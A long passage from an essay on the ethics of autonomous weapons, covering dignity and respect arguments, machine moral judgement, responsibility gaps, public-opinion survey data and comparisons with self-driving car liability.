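The philosopher Peter Asaro made a related argument about human rights in 2012. He thought that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether it is justified in that case, so nobody may delegate the decision to a machine. The ICRC also appeals to dignity. It wants governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, but only restrict those that target military objects.

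The ICRC's distinction between targeting people and targeting objects is hard to justify by dignity alone. A tank usually has a crew, who have as much dignity as a soldier on foot. Anyone who would let a machine attack the tank but not the foot soldier needs some other reason, such as the difficulty of recognising surrender.

A bomb, like an autonomous weapon, does not understand that a life is at stake. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that the pilot who drops it does, but so does the commander who launches an autonomous weapon, who may know as much about the people below as the crew of a high-flying bomber. The laws of war also allow soldiers to kill one another in ways that leave the victims burned or bleeding to death, and it is hard to see how a human decision gives such a death much dignity.

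Heyns was more convincing about mercy. George Orwell described an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War who ran along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot, because the man was "visibly a fellow-creature". The laws of war would have let him shoot, and a machine programmed to attack lawful targets would have fired. Handing the decision to machines would prevent both such acts of mercy and killings out of hatred, and nobody knows which are more common.

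### Respect for the enemy

Sparrow looks for a deeper explanation in the work of the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who thought that we must treat even our enemies as persons. Nagel held that whatever we do to someone intentionally must be aimed at them as a subject, not just at the situation they are part of. A soldier who shoots at an enemy machine-gunner is responding to what that person is doing. A soldier who holds fire because someone is a civilian is also responding to something about that person. Sparrow applies this to autonomous weapons:

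1. Killing in war is permissible only if it is compatible with respect for the person killed.
2. Respect requires a relationship between that person and whoever decides to kill them.
3. When an autonomous weapon chooses a target, nobody decides whether that person lives or dies, so the relationship is missing.
4. So killing with an autonomous weapon is wrong, however accurate it is.

Sparrow himself finds a weakness in this argument. The relationship is missing only if the robot is the killer. If the robot is a tool, the killer is the officer who launched it, and the officer can have the right attitude to the enemy. The officer doesn't know exactly who will die, but neither does someone who launches a cruise missile at a set of coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. When a soldier lays a mine, it may not even be settled yet who it will kill.

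The comparison with mines doesn't entirely help the defenders of autonomous weapons, because many people are uneasy about mines too. Most countries have joined a 1997 treaty banning mines designed to kill people. But a major reason for the ban was that these mines keep killing civilians long after a war ends, which is an objection to their results rather than to a lack of respect.

Defenders also have some trouble describing the robot as a mere tool, because the more they praise it for making complex decisions without help, the less it looks like something that only carries out an officer's intentions. Sparrow has argued elsewhere that this makes it difficult to hold anyone responsible, which is a separate problem. But here he accepts that at least some of the weapons now in development are probably just tools.

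Sparrow therefore turns to a different argument, about what we express when we send a robot to kill someone. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime even though the dead feel nothing, because it shows contempt for them. What counts as mutilation depends partly on custom, but the duty to respect the dead is more fundamental than any custom. Sparrow thinks most people already feel that using a robot to kill someone similarly shows contempt, by treating the person like vermin. He concludes that if killing by robot has that meaning in our society, it is wrong.

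One reply is that the victim may die from the same missile whether a robot, a remotely flown drone or a crewed helicopter fires it. Sparrow answers that if the robot is only a means of killing, then it is part of the weapon, and the officer who launches it is using something very different from a missile. That is fair, but his conclusion now depends on what people think, so the wrong would disappear if they got used to robots in war. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2024) objects that norms about weapons vary between cultures and even individuals, and that anyone who wants governments to give up a potentially transformative technology needs better grounds than that. Sparrow would answer that bans usually begin amid such disagreement. Many people once considered chemical weapons, for example, a legitimate way to fight.

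In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter whether a soldier is killed by a person or a machine. They suggest that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, but only to enemy soldiers. A machine can't understand the value of a life, so a commander can't pass enemy soldiers' permission on to it. This would explain why the objection applies to machines in particular. But soldiers never sign such an agreement, and many conscripts had no choice about fighting. It is also unclear why soldiers would agree to let an enemy kill them with a mine but not with a more discriminating machine.

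### Can a machine exercise moral judgement?

Strawser also helped to write one of the best-known arguments against autonomous weapons. He, Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins published it in 2015. They wanted an objection that better technology could never answer, and they hoped it would not condemn self-driving cars as well. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets out the first half of their argument:

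1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can write moral judgement down as a complete set of rules.
2. Moral judgement can't be written down in this way.
3. So machines can't exercise moral judgement.

Several philosophers have argued that morality cannot be fully written down as rules. John McDowell, following Aristotle, thought that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy went further and denied that moral judgement relies on general principles at all. Suppose a programmer tells a weapon to attack anyone who carries a rifle into an enemy trench. It will attack a medic who is bringing back a wounded man and his rifle. The programmer can add an exception for medics, but there will always be another case that nobody thought of.

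The claim that machines need a complete set of rules is weaker. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that software can learn from examples instead. This reply is much more persuasive now than in 2015, because chatbots often give sensible answers to unfamiliar moral questions even though nobody has written out all the rules.

Purves and colleagues could reply that sensible answers are not the same as moral judgement. They mention several things that judgement might require, including conscious experience, practical wisdom and the ability to adjust one's principles and reactions to particular cases until they fit together. They don't choose between these because they think no computer could have any of them. This is a very confident claim about questions philosophers have not settled. A chatbot can at least imitate adjusting principles to fit cases, and whether it is conscious is a separate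 question from whether it can tell that a medic is not a target.

Even if machines can't exercise moral judgement, they might still do less harm than humans. Purves and colleagues accept that machines might make fewer empirical mistakes, such as taking a shovel for a rifle, and fewer practical mistakes, such as firing too late and hitting someone else. They distinguish these from moral mistakes, in which a weapon has all the facts right but attacks someone it should have spared. Philosophical Disquisitions gives the example of a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement that does so 5% of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, the soldier would pick 200 wrong targets and the machine 50, and few people would choose the soldier just because he had better moral judgement.

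### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues have a second argument, which applies even if the machine always chooses the target that a good soldier would have chosen:

1. Killing in war is morally flawed unless the killer acts for the right reasons.
2. A machine can't act for the right reasons, because it can't act for reasons at all.
3. So there is something wrong with every killing that a machine decides on.

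The idea that reasons matter is part of traditional just war theory, which requires people to fight with the right intention. It also fits how we judge bombers. One bomber destroys a weapons factory, knowing that some civilians nearby will die. Another kills the same number of civilians on purpose, to frighten the rest. Most people think the second is worse.

Purves and colleagues also ask us to imagine a racist who joins the army because he hates the enemy's ethnic group, but who fights in a just war and kills only lawful targets. Another of their soldiers is a sociopath who also obeys the laws of war, but moral reasons mean nothing to him. Purves and colleagues think we would be uneasy about sending either to fight, and that a machine is like the sociopath. Some real soldiers are sociopaths, but failing to keep a few of them out of the army is different from deliberately recruiting thousands.

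It is natural to be uneasy about the sociopath, but surely this is partly because we don't trust him. He obeys the rules today, but we wonder what he will do when no officer is watching. To test the argument, we have to imagine being certain that he will never break them. Any unease that remains seems to be about what kind of person he is rather than whether the people he kills have been wronged.

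Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, replies that Purves and colleagues are comparing machines with ideal soldiers. Real soldiers will probably act for the right reasons, but they may also act out of hatred or revenge. A machine can't act for right or wrong reasons, and Young thinks it is better to send something that can't have a wrong reason than someone who might. That conclusion depends on how bad it is to act for no reason compared with acting for a bad one, but the reply does show that the argument doesn't automatically favour real soldiers.

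Another reply is that the commander's reasons are the ones that count. Soldiers rarely kill for purposes of their own, since they act for a state and under orders. In the bombing example, the two attacks would still differ if they were automated, because the commander's choice to give the weapon the profile of a factory or of a crowd shows what the commander is trying to do. Purves and colleagues answer that a person's own intentions still matter when they act in an official role. We care, for example, whether a police officer who shoots a suspect did so out of racism. But the officer in that case has bad intentions, while the machine has no intentions that could conflict with the commander's.

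The right-reasons argument also has an odd consequence for mines. Suppose a new mine could tell soldiers from civilians and exploded only under soldiers. Purves and colleagues accept that this mine faces a serious objection that an ordinary one does not, because only the new mine chooses whom to kill, and it does so without the right reasons. They also accept that sparing civilians is a moral improvement that must be weighed against this objection. Most people would probably find it very easy to decide in favor of the new mine, which suggests that the objection doesn't count for much.

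Purves and colleagues don't support an absolute ban. They think there is always a strong reason against letting a machine make life-or-death decisions, but concede that other considerations can outweigh it, for example if machines make far fewer mistakes than soldiers. We then need to know how strong the reason is. Suppose soldiers would make 51 wrongful attacks and machines 50. If having someone who acts for the right reasons isn't worth one more wrongful attack, the right-reasons argument can only decide cases where the options are otherwise equal. If it is worth one more, someone has to say how many more would be too many.

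### Does the argument condemn self-driving cars?

A self-driving car can't act for the right reasons any more than an autonomous weapon can. Purves and colleagues hope their argument doesn't condemn the cars, but they don't think it fails if it condemns them too. They object to machines making life-or-death decisions, whatever the machines are for. Armies use autonomous weapons to make such decisions, while people use a car to get somewhere, and it may never have to choose between two lives. The lives that safer driving saves can also outweigh the objection. Purves and colleagues expect cars to save those lives by making fewer empirical and practical mistakes, not by exercising better moral judgement.

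This is a reasonable answer for crashes in which someone is bound to die, because such crashes are so rare. But a car also makes small moral choices all day, such as how to divide a little risk between a cyclist and its passenger. If it matters that whoever imposes a deadly risk does so for the right reasons, it ought to matter here too, though only a little each time. Purves and colleagues can still say that the benefits outweigh the objection, but then the difference between cars and weapons depends on how many lives each saves or takes, which is the kind of calculation they were trying to avoid.

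### Moral receptiveness

In 2023 the debate gained a broader idea, moral receptiveness. A morally receptive person notices when a situation raises a moral question and can reason about it even if it is unlike anything they have met before. They also want to get the answer right, and it troubles them that they might not. The argument is as follows:

1. We owe it to each other to leave serious moral decisions to those who are able to want to do the right thing.
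2. Machines can't want to do the right thing.
3. So there is a reason not to let machines decide whom to harm.

Sorting recycling doesn't require moral receptiveness, but we wouldn't appoint a psychopath as a criminal judge, even one who knew the law perfectly. The fact that some people lack moral receptiveness doesn't justify using machines, because we have reason to keep those people away from such decisions too. On this view, some choices ought to be difficult. A commander who found it easy to order a strike that would kill children would be missing something morally important, even if the order was justified.

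Chatbots can already imitate noticing moral questions and reasoning about them fairly well, so the argument depends mostly on wanting to do right. One reason this matters is that a soldier who is uneasy about a target may take another look and spot a mistake. But if that is why moral receptiveness is valuable, careful tests should show that receptive people make fewer mistakes than machines, and the objection would fail if the tests didn't show this. If moral receptiveness is valuable for its own sake, we must again ask how many lives it is worth.

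Moral receptiveness can also do lasting harm to the people who have it. A soldier who has had to make a terrible choice may suffer for decades, and using a machine would spare them that. Purves and colleagues recognise this benefit but don't think it is enough by itself to justify using machines. They conclude that a society should be more careful about whom it asks to make such choices.

### What do people think?

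Public opinion matters more to Sparrow's argument than to the others because he relies on a widely shared feeling that killing by robot is disrespectful. The survey he cited in 2016 found strong hostility to letting robots kill people, but the better evidence now available is more mixed.

For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 adults online between January and March 2026, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three directly involved lethal force and three didn't. Within each group, the AI's role ranged from helping people decide to acting by itself. The table shows the average ratings for three of the six uses.

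| Country | Analysing satellite images to find supply routes | Suggesting attacks during combat | Destroying enemy units without human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.50 | 5.40 | 4.98 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| France | 5.39 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.28 | 5.06 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.45 | 3.89 |
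| United States | 5.22 | 4.83 | 4.31 |

In every country, people were less supportive of the lethal uses than of the others, and least supportive of the system that destroys enemy units by itself. Removing the human also made more difference to their support when the use was lethal. Yet the United Kingdom was the only country where the average rating for this last system fell below 4, the middle of the scale.

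The same people strongly agreed that machines should never make life-or-death decisions without human control. Average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7 was 6.17 in Germany and 5.49 in China, where it was lowest. Yet Germans were, on average, slightly favourable to a system that seems to violate this principle. The wording may explain some of this. Jungherr and colleagues called the autonomous system a "defence system", which sounds more acceptable than a drone hunting for people, and "enemy units" might make people think of vehicles. The researchers expect that an offensive weapon would have met more moral opposition.

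People's general attitudes to AI predicted their ratings better than their moral opposition to lethal autonomy did. For the autonomous system, a belief in the benefits of AI that was one standard deviation stronger was associated with a rating about 0.74 points higher, while moral opposition that was one standard deviation stronger was associated with a rating only 0.17 points lower. Across all six uses, moral opposition made almost no difference.

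These ratings probably make the public look a little more favourable than it is. The share of people who said they couldn't assess any of the six uses ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France, and people with stronger moral objections were more likely to leave all six unrated. The gap between the ratings for suggesting an attack and destroying a unit also doesn't measure the effect of autonomy alone, because the two uses differ in more than the human's role.

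The results partly support Sparrow's argument. They show that people in very different countries are uneasy about autonomous killing. But they don't show that people consider it disrespectful in the way that mutilating a corpse is, which few people would rate as moderately appropriate even if someone called it defence.

Opinion is much weaker evidence for the other arguments, because a popular view can still be unjust, as with the Moral Machine. The survey also didn't ask about a machine that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers, so some people may have rated the autonomous system poorly only because they expected it to hit the wrong target. Jungherr and colleagues cite earlier research that found opposition based both on moral conviction and on doubts about how well the weapons would work. A survey could separate the two by telling some people that the machine kills half as many civilians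 as soldiers do, and others that it kills the same number. Asking people in places like Ukraine, which was not one of the nine countries, would be especially useful because they might be directly affected by these weapons.

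## Who is responsible when no person made the decision?

A court can try a soldier who shoots prisoners, but it is less clear whom to try if an autonomous weapon attacks people who have surrendered, even if everyone agrees that the attack was wrong. A responsibility gap arises when a machine does harm and it would be unfair to blame any person for it. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is about machines that learn. He thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

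### Sparrow's argument

The best-known version of the problem in war comes from Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft hasn't mistaken them for anyone else. It has its own reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much or that killing them would frighten other soldiers. A person who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow's argument is as follows:

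1. An army may use a weapon only if it is normally possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. It would be unfair to hold the programmers responsible for what this weapon does.
3. It would also be unfair to hold the commander responsible.
4. Nobody can hold the machine itself responsible.
5. So an army may not use the weapon.

Sparrow supports the first step by arguing that killing people without anyone having to answer for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why they died. He adds that courts could not punish or deter war criminals if they could not identify them. Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to weapons that make this the usual result. He thinks landmines are wrong partly for the same reason.

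The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people, and a machine that learns from experience may make choices they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Whether the commanding officer is responsible depends on the kind of weapon. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and has to answer for it if one does. Sparrow thinks the same is true of a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence but do not determine what it does.

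Sparrow thinks a machine can be responsible only if it can be punished, and can be punished only if it can suffer. An army could destroy the aircraft, but this would punish it only if it could suffer in a way that might move us to pity. If it could, we would have to care about its death as much as a soldier's, and there would be little point in sending it to war in a soldier's place.

An army could declare the commander responsible. Sparrow considers this the only available solution, but an unjust one, because the commander might go to prison for something they did not control.

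Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than his paper's title suggests. He accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were like other long-range weapons that sometimes go astray. If the Ukrainian account is right, the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was also like them, because somebody chose to send it to a filling station in a city and its software had no motives of its own. Davidovic worries about AI agents that break a goal into smaller goals and revise them, and these are closer to Sparrow's aircraft.

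### What the commander controls

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, replies that commanders have more control than Sparrow thinks. Himmelreich says a person controls an outcome if they could give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not happen without that order. By this definition, a commander who sends a drone to patrol a region controls whether it might bomb anything at all, but not whether it bombs one particular truck, because in a slightly different situation it might have bombed another.

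In one of Himmelreich's examples, a killer switches on a machine that randomly kills one of two victims. The killer does not control which one dies but is obviously responsible. A commander who hopes the drone will spare prisoners is more like the leader of a mountain rescue team who sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the rescue is dangerous. When the climber and a ranger die, the leader has to justify the decision, and perhaps apologise, but is to blame only if it was reckless or negligent.

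Sparrow's commander must likewise explain why they sent the aircraft. If it had attacked surrendering soldiers in tests, the commander is to blame for using it. If it had behaved perfectly in thousands of realistic tests, the commander may have done nothing wrong. Himmelreich has then found someone responsible for taking a risk, but no one guilty of murder. This may be enough for relatives who want to know who sent the aircraft and why, but it won't satisfy those who want to see a murderer punished.

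Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply more forcefully to this example. Sparrow had compared his machine to a child soldier, who can make choices but is too young to be fully responsible for them. Simpson and Müller point out that the adults who arm child soldiers are clearly to blame for what the children do. Similarly, it is negligent to let a learner driver drive off alone, or to arm a machine that can form its own reasons for killing but does not understand why it must spare prisoners. This seems right, and it means Sparrow's description of the aircraft weakens his own argument, because the more independent he makes it, the more reckless it is to give it bombs.

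In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman describes the real case of Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who told a psychiatrist and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. He and other soldiers later raped and murdered a 14-year-old girl and killed her family. Green was fully to blame for what he did, but his superiors were also to blame for leaving him armed and on duty.

Wood (2025) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that people can keep control and responsibility if they use such systems to extend their own will. This fits the Harpy, which attacks the kinds of radar that people listed for it, but fits Sparrow's aircraft poorly because nobody wanted the prisoners dead.

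### What programmers can foresee

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017), Swoboda argues that programmers are responsible because they control when and how a weapon learns and can predict its behaviour in general, if not in every case. For example, they could stop it from learning once testing is complete, so that the army uses the version it tested. If Sparrow's aircraft learned to kill prisoners because its programmers had rewarded it for cutting costs and let it keep learning in combat, the programmers would be hard to excuse.

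Knowing that a weapon will make a terrible mistake in about one attack in 10,000 is different from foreseeing a particular massacre. Hundreds of people may also have worked on the software, each doing their part competently. Miller argues that unpredictability doesn't necessarily rule out weapons that learn, as long as they are used only under restricted conditions.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

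Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept Sparrow's argument that neither the programmers nor the machine can be the right target for punishment. They propose that a senior person, such as a president or general, publicly agree beforehand to take the blame for whatever the machines do. They call this "blank check" responsibility. Accepting it would be a condition of holding the office, just as a ship's captain accepts blame for what the crew does. If nobody agrees to this, they argue, the army should not use the machines.

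Sparrow objected that it is unfair to punish officers for what they did not control. Champagne and Tonkens answer that it is not unfair to punish someone who freely took the risk. A general who could go to prison for what the aircraft did would also have a strong reason to insist on thorough testing. They don't endorse autonomous weapons, and suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign an agreement to accept this risk. If none would, that might be enough to halt the weapons' development.

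Consent can transfer some kinds of responsibility but not others. I can agree to pay your debts, but no court would let me serve your prison sentence, because I would still be innocent. Similarly, if a general signed a promise to take responsibility for an aircraft, tested it thoroughly and had every reason to trust it, the promise would give the victims' relatives somebody to punish but would not make the general guilty. It would also be worth little if the person who signed was a president whom no court could realistically try. But it is a good way to settle who must explain what happened and pay compensation.

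### Deaths that are nobody's fault

Simpson and Müller also question whether every wrongful death needs a culprit. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain conditions, officials inspect it, and drivers obey the weight limit. If the bridge collapses because someone drove a 7-ton truck over it despite a 5-ton limit, the driver is to blame, and if it collapses because the concrete contained too much sand, the engineer is to blame. But if a once-in-300-years flood sweeps the bridge away, it may be nobody's fault, because the money for a stronger bridge could have done more good elsewhere.

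Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability the "tolerance level". For weapons, governments would set it, engineers would build to it, and commanders would stay within the conditions it assumed. If they all did so, the weapon might still kill some civilians, and nobody would be to blame. That outcome is acceptable only if the weapon exposes civilians to less risk than an all-human army would, and if that risk is as low as technology allows. If soldiers would kill 30 civilians in a campaign and machines would kill 20, the machines meet the first condition. But if an available sensor would reduce the toll to 12, they fail the second, and whoever approved them without the sensor is to blame.

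This reply works better for ordinary accidents than for Sparrow's aircraft. A weapon might be reliable enough to use even if it very occasionally failed to detect a white flag through smoke. But no responsible government would license a weapon that recognized the flag as a surrender and attacked anyway, because something would be wrong with its aims.

Even for accidents, a tolerance level can make it hard to establish what went wrong. Suppose a government allows one wrongful target in every 100, and a weapon attacks five civilians among its first 300 targets. A weapon that just met the standard would attack five or more civilians about 18% of the time, so this record would not prove that anyone was at fault. The families would have to wait for more data, which only the army could collect. Simpson and Müller want governments to regulate these weapons and international organisations to hold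 irresponsible states to account, but that is much harder than inspecting bridges.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame sometimes falls on the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

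Elish's first example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the tank that mattered, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Managers had known for weeks about a problem with the pipe whose blockage set off the accident. Yet two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident "primarily on human error".

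In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the plane to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring autopilots. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it. The angle soon became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

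American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so when the pilot and autopilot together fail, only the pilot can officially have malfunctioned. Elish expects self-driving cars to create similar problems. In the Arizona Uber case she discusses, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company.

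These cases illustrate how the blame can shift, but a few famous accidents can't show how often it does. The operators also made mistakes, as Elish acknowledges. In the 1980s, by contrast, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to the manufacturer. The public didn't hear about the first overdose for nearly two years, and by then investigators had traced the fault. Elish thinks operators are most at risk of being blamed when an accident is immediately big news.

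A soldier who has 20 seconds to approve a strike could easily become a moral crumple zone. Champagne and Tonkens suggest protecting frontline soldiers by letting them formally record that they are unwilling to deploy a machine and do not accept responsibility for it. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, worries more about senior people, who may use the machines as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgement. Both problems can occur in the same army if a general relies on the operator's approval and the operator relies on the machine.

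### Blame, guilt, compensation and explanation

People disagree partly because "responsible" has several meanings. You deserve moral blame if you acted wrongly, for example by being cruel or careless. You are guilty of a crime if a prosecutor can prove every element of an offence, usually including your state of mind. You may owe compensation without having done anything wrong, as an employer often does when an employee injures someone. And you may have a duty to explain a decision simply because you were in charge of it.

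The table applies these meanings to two versions of the attack on the surrendering soldiers. In the first, the aircraft had passed every reasonable test. In the second, the commander knew it had failed some tests and sent it anyway.

| Kind of responsibility | Aircraft passed its tests | Commander ignored failed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | Probably nobody | The commander |
| Criminal guilt | Probably nobody | Perhaps the commander |
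| Duty to compensate | The state that sent the aircraft | The state that sent the aircraft |
| Duty to explain | The commander and the army | The commander and the army |

Even if nobody deserves blame or punishment, a state can still compensate the victims' families and publish an honest account of what happened.

The gap is most likely in criminal law. Schieman replies to Sparrow by appealing to command responsibility, the principle that commanders must answer for crimes they should have prevented. After the Second World War, the Americans executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for failing to stop his troops' atrocities. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions makes superiors responsible if they had information from which they should have concluded that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and did not do everything feasible to stop it.

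However, a machine can't commit a crime and isn't a subordinate in the ordinary legal sense, so a defence lawyer could argue that the rule doesn't apply. Treating the aircraft as a weapon avoids that problem, but prosecutors would then usually have to show what the commander knew or intended. Schieman also notes that American military law has no specific offence based on command responsibility. The moral principle is easier to extend than the law, because commanders already have to judge whether their soldiers are fit to be given weapons, and they can make the same judgement about a machine.

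### Fewer victims or more redress?

Suppose soldiers in a long war would unlawfully kill 100 prisoners, and courts would convict someone for 20 of those killings. Machines in their place would kill 40, but nobody would be guilty. An army that chose the soldiers because courts could punish some of them would be accepting 60 more deaths for the sake of 20 convictions. That seems perverse, since the main reason to punish people who kill prisoners is that prisoners should not die.

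If the machines would also kill 100, the possibility of justice would be a good reason to prefer soldiers. It may also matter when the numbers are close. The number of deaths may itself depend on punishment, because an army that never has to answer for its machines may stop trying to improve them, and they may end up killing 80 instead of 40.

Some of the 40 may not be among the 100 who would have died if the army had sent soldiers, and their families can hardly be expected to take comfort from the lower total. But the army can compensate all 40 families and explain each death to them without finding a culprit, so it gives up only punishment in return for fewer deaths. Punishment is also far from certain when human soldiers do the killing.

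### After a car crash

Courts can divide responsibility for a car crash between a person and a company. In 2019 George McGee was driving through Key Largo, Florida, using Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system that the driver has to supervise. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

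In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay a further $200 million as punishment. Tesla said it would appeal, and that McGee alone was at fault because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. McGee was the driver by SAE's definition, but the jury did not place all the blame on him.

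Driverless cars can create a small responsibility gap in traffic law. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. California had already passed a law, due to take effect in July 2026, that lets police send the company a notice of the violation.

A company can also commit a crime by misreporting a crash. After the Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, the company gave federal regulators a report that left out the dragging. In 2024 it admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for that offense, not for the injury.

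Britain has tried to settle these questions before self-driving cars become common. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each authorised self-driving car must have a company that is responsible for how it drives. Regulators can fine the company or suspend the authorisation, and it is a crime to withhold safety information from them or give them false information. A person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, although they may still have to take over when the car signals them to. The government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

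Under an earlier British law, passed in 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured cyclist does not have to work out whether the problem was a sensor, a software update or a map. Together, the two laws make the insurer responsible for paying the victim and the company responsible for the driving, without requiring anyone to identify a programmer who was at fault.

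### After an attack

Civilians harmed in war can expect much less, even when people made every decision. On 29 August 2021, the crew of an American drone fired at a car in Kabul that they believed was carrying explosives for an attack. They killed ten civilians, including seven children. The Pentagon admitted the mistake within three weeks and offered condolence payments, but announced in December that it would not punish anyone.

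Such families also find it very hard to sue. American law excludes claims arising from the military's combat activities in wartime. The military can make voluntary payments without admitting liability, and in 2019 Congress authorised up to $3 million a year for them. The Florida jury's award against Tesla in a single case was about 80 times that annual limit.

Under the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a state that breaks the rules must pay compensation if the case demands it, and it is responsible for everything its armed forces do. In principle, then, the state has to answer for an unlawful attack even if a machine picked the target. But the rule gives victims no court in which to sue. Relatives of the people killed in Zaporizhzhia can submit a claim to the Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023. The register records claims and evidence but does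 not pay anyone, and Russia has not agreed to pay.

Autonomy could make these problems worse by giving an army one more thing to blame. It could also make them easier to investigate, because a weapon can record what its sensors detected and the target profile it matched that to, while a frightened soldier may remember little or lie. The records would help the families only if the army had to keep them and show them to someone independent.

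## Why do autonomous weapons and self-driving cars raise different questions?

A self-driving car can kill a pedestrian because it is faulty, because a hacker has taken control of it, or because its software mistakes a person for a shadow, and there may be no driver to blame. Critics of autonomous weapons cite the same four problems as reasons for a ban, while philosophers who write about cars usually treat them as problems to solve. Dombrovszki called this a double standard in 2021. He concluded that unless someone can name a morally relevant feature that sets the weapons apart from other AI that can kill, we should either welcome both or reject both.

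### Which parallels hold?

Autonomous weapons and self-driving cars are most alike in how hard it can be to say who is responsible when they kill someone. The candidates are much the same: the machine, its maker, and the owner or commander who sent it out. Dombrovszki observes that writers on cars hope to close this responsibility gap, while writers on weapons often conclude that it can't be closed. He is right that the gap by itself can't support both attitudes. He imagines developers buying software written for cars and using it in an infantry fighting vehicle without its programmers knowing. But the remedies differ. An injured cyclist in Britain can claim from an insurer without identifying who was responsible, while a family in a war zone rarely has anyone to claim from.

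Both autonomous weapons and self-driving cars can also malfunction or be hacked. Dombrovszki answers the objection that a weapon would do more damage by noting that a car can hit a crowd, and that connecting cars to a city's traffic systems will create new ways to attack them. This is a fair reply, since one fault or one hacker could affect thousands of cars at once.

He goes too far when he suggests that the weapons might be safer than the cars because they would operate "in militarized zones only", where a failure would harm only combatants. Armies fight in cities, and the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was heading for a filling station. Even in an empty desert, a weapon can hit its own side, as the Patriot batteries did in Iraq.

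The parallel between self-driving cars and autonomous weapons is weakest for misidentification. Driving in a city is hard, but the software mainly has to detect that somebody is there and predict where they will go, so a taxi can brake for a soldier or a postman without knowing which it has detected. An autonomous weapon is useless or dangerous unless it can tell them apart.

Another parallel, which Dombrovszki doesn't draw, is that machines may lead to more wars and more traffic by making both war and taxi rides cheaper. Waymo replies that total driving would have to rise by over 80% before its cars caused a net increase in crashes, but this understates the company's case. If cars with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile replaced all human drivers, people would have to travel more than five times as far to have as many crashes as before, and few people have reason to travel that much. The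 number of attacks in a war has no such limit, and a machine that makes half as many mistakes per attack will still kill more civilians if the army attacks three times as often.

### Killing as a purpose and as a failure

The most obvious difference is that autonomous weapons are meant to kill, while self-driving cars kill only when something goes wrong. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser relied on this difference when they tried to keep their right-reasons argument from ruling out cars, and they added that weapons would make lethal decisions far more often. Dombrovszki replies that soldiers are legitimate targets in a just war, so only accidental civilian deaths should count in the comparison. He accepts that weapons still come out worse than cars, but thinks the difference is slight.

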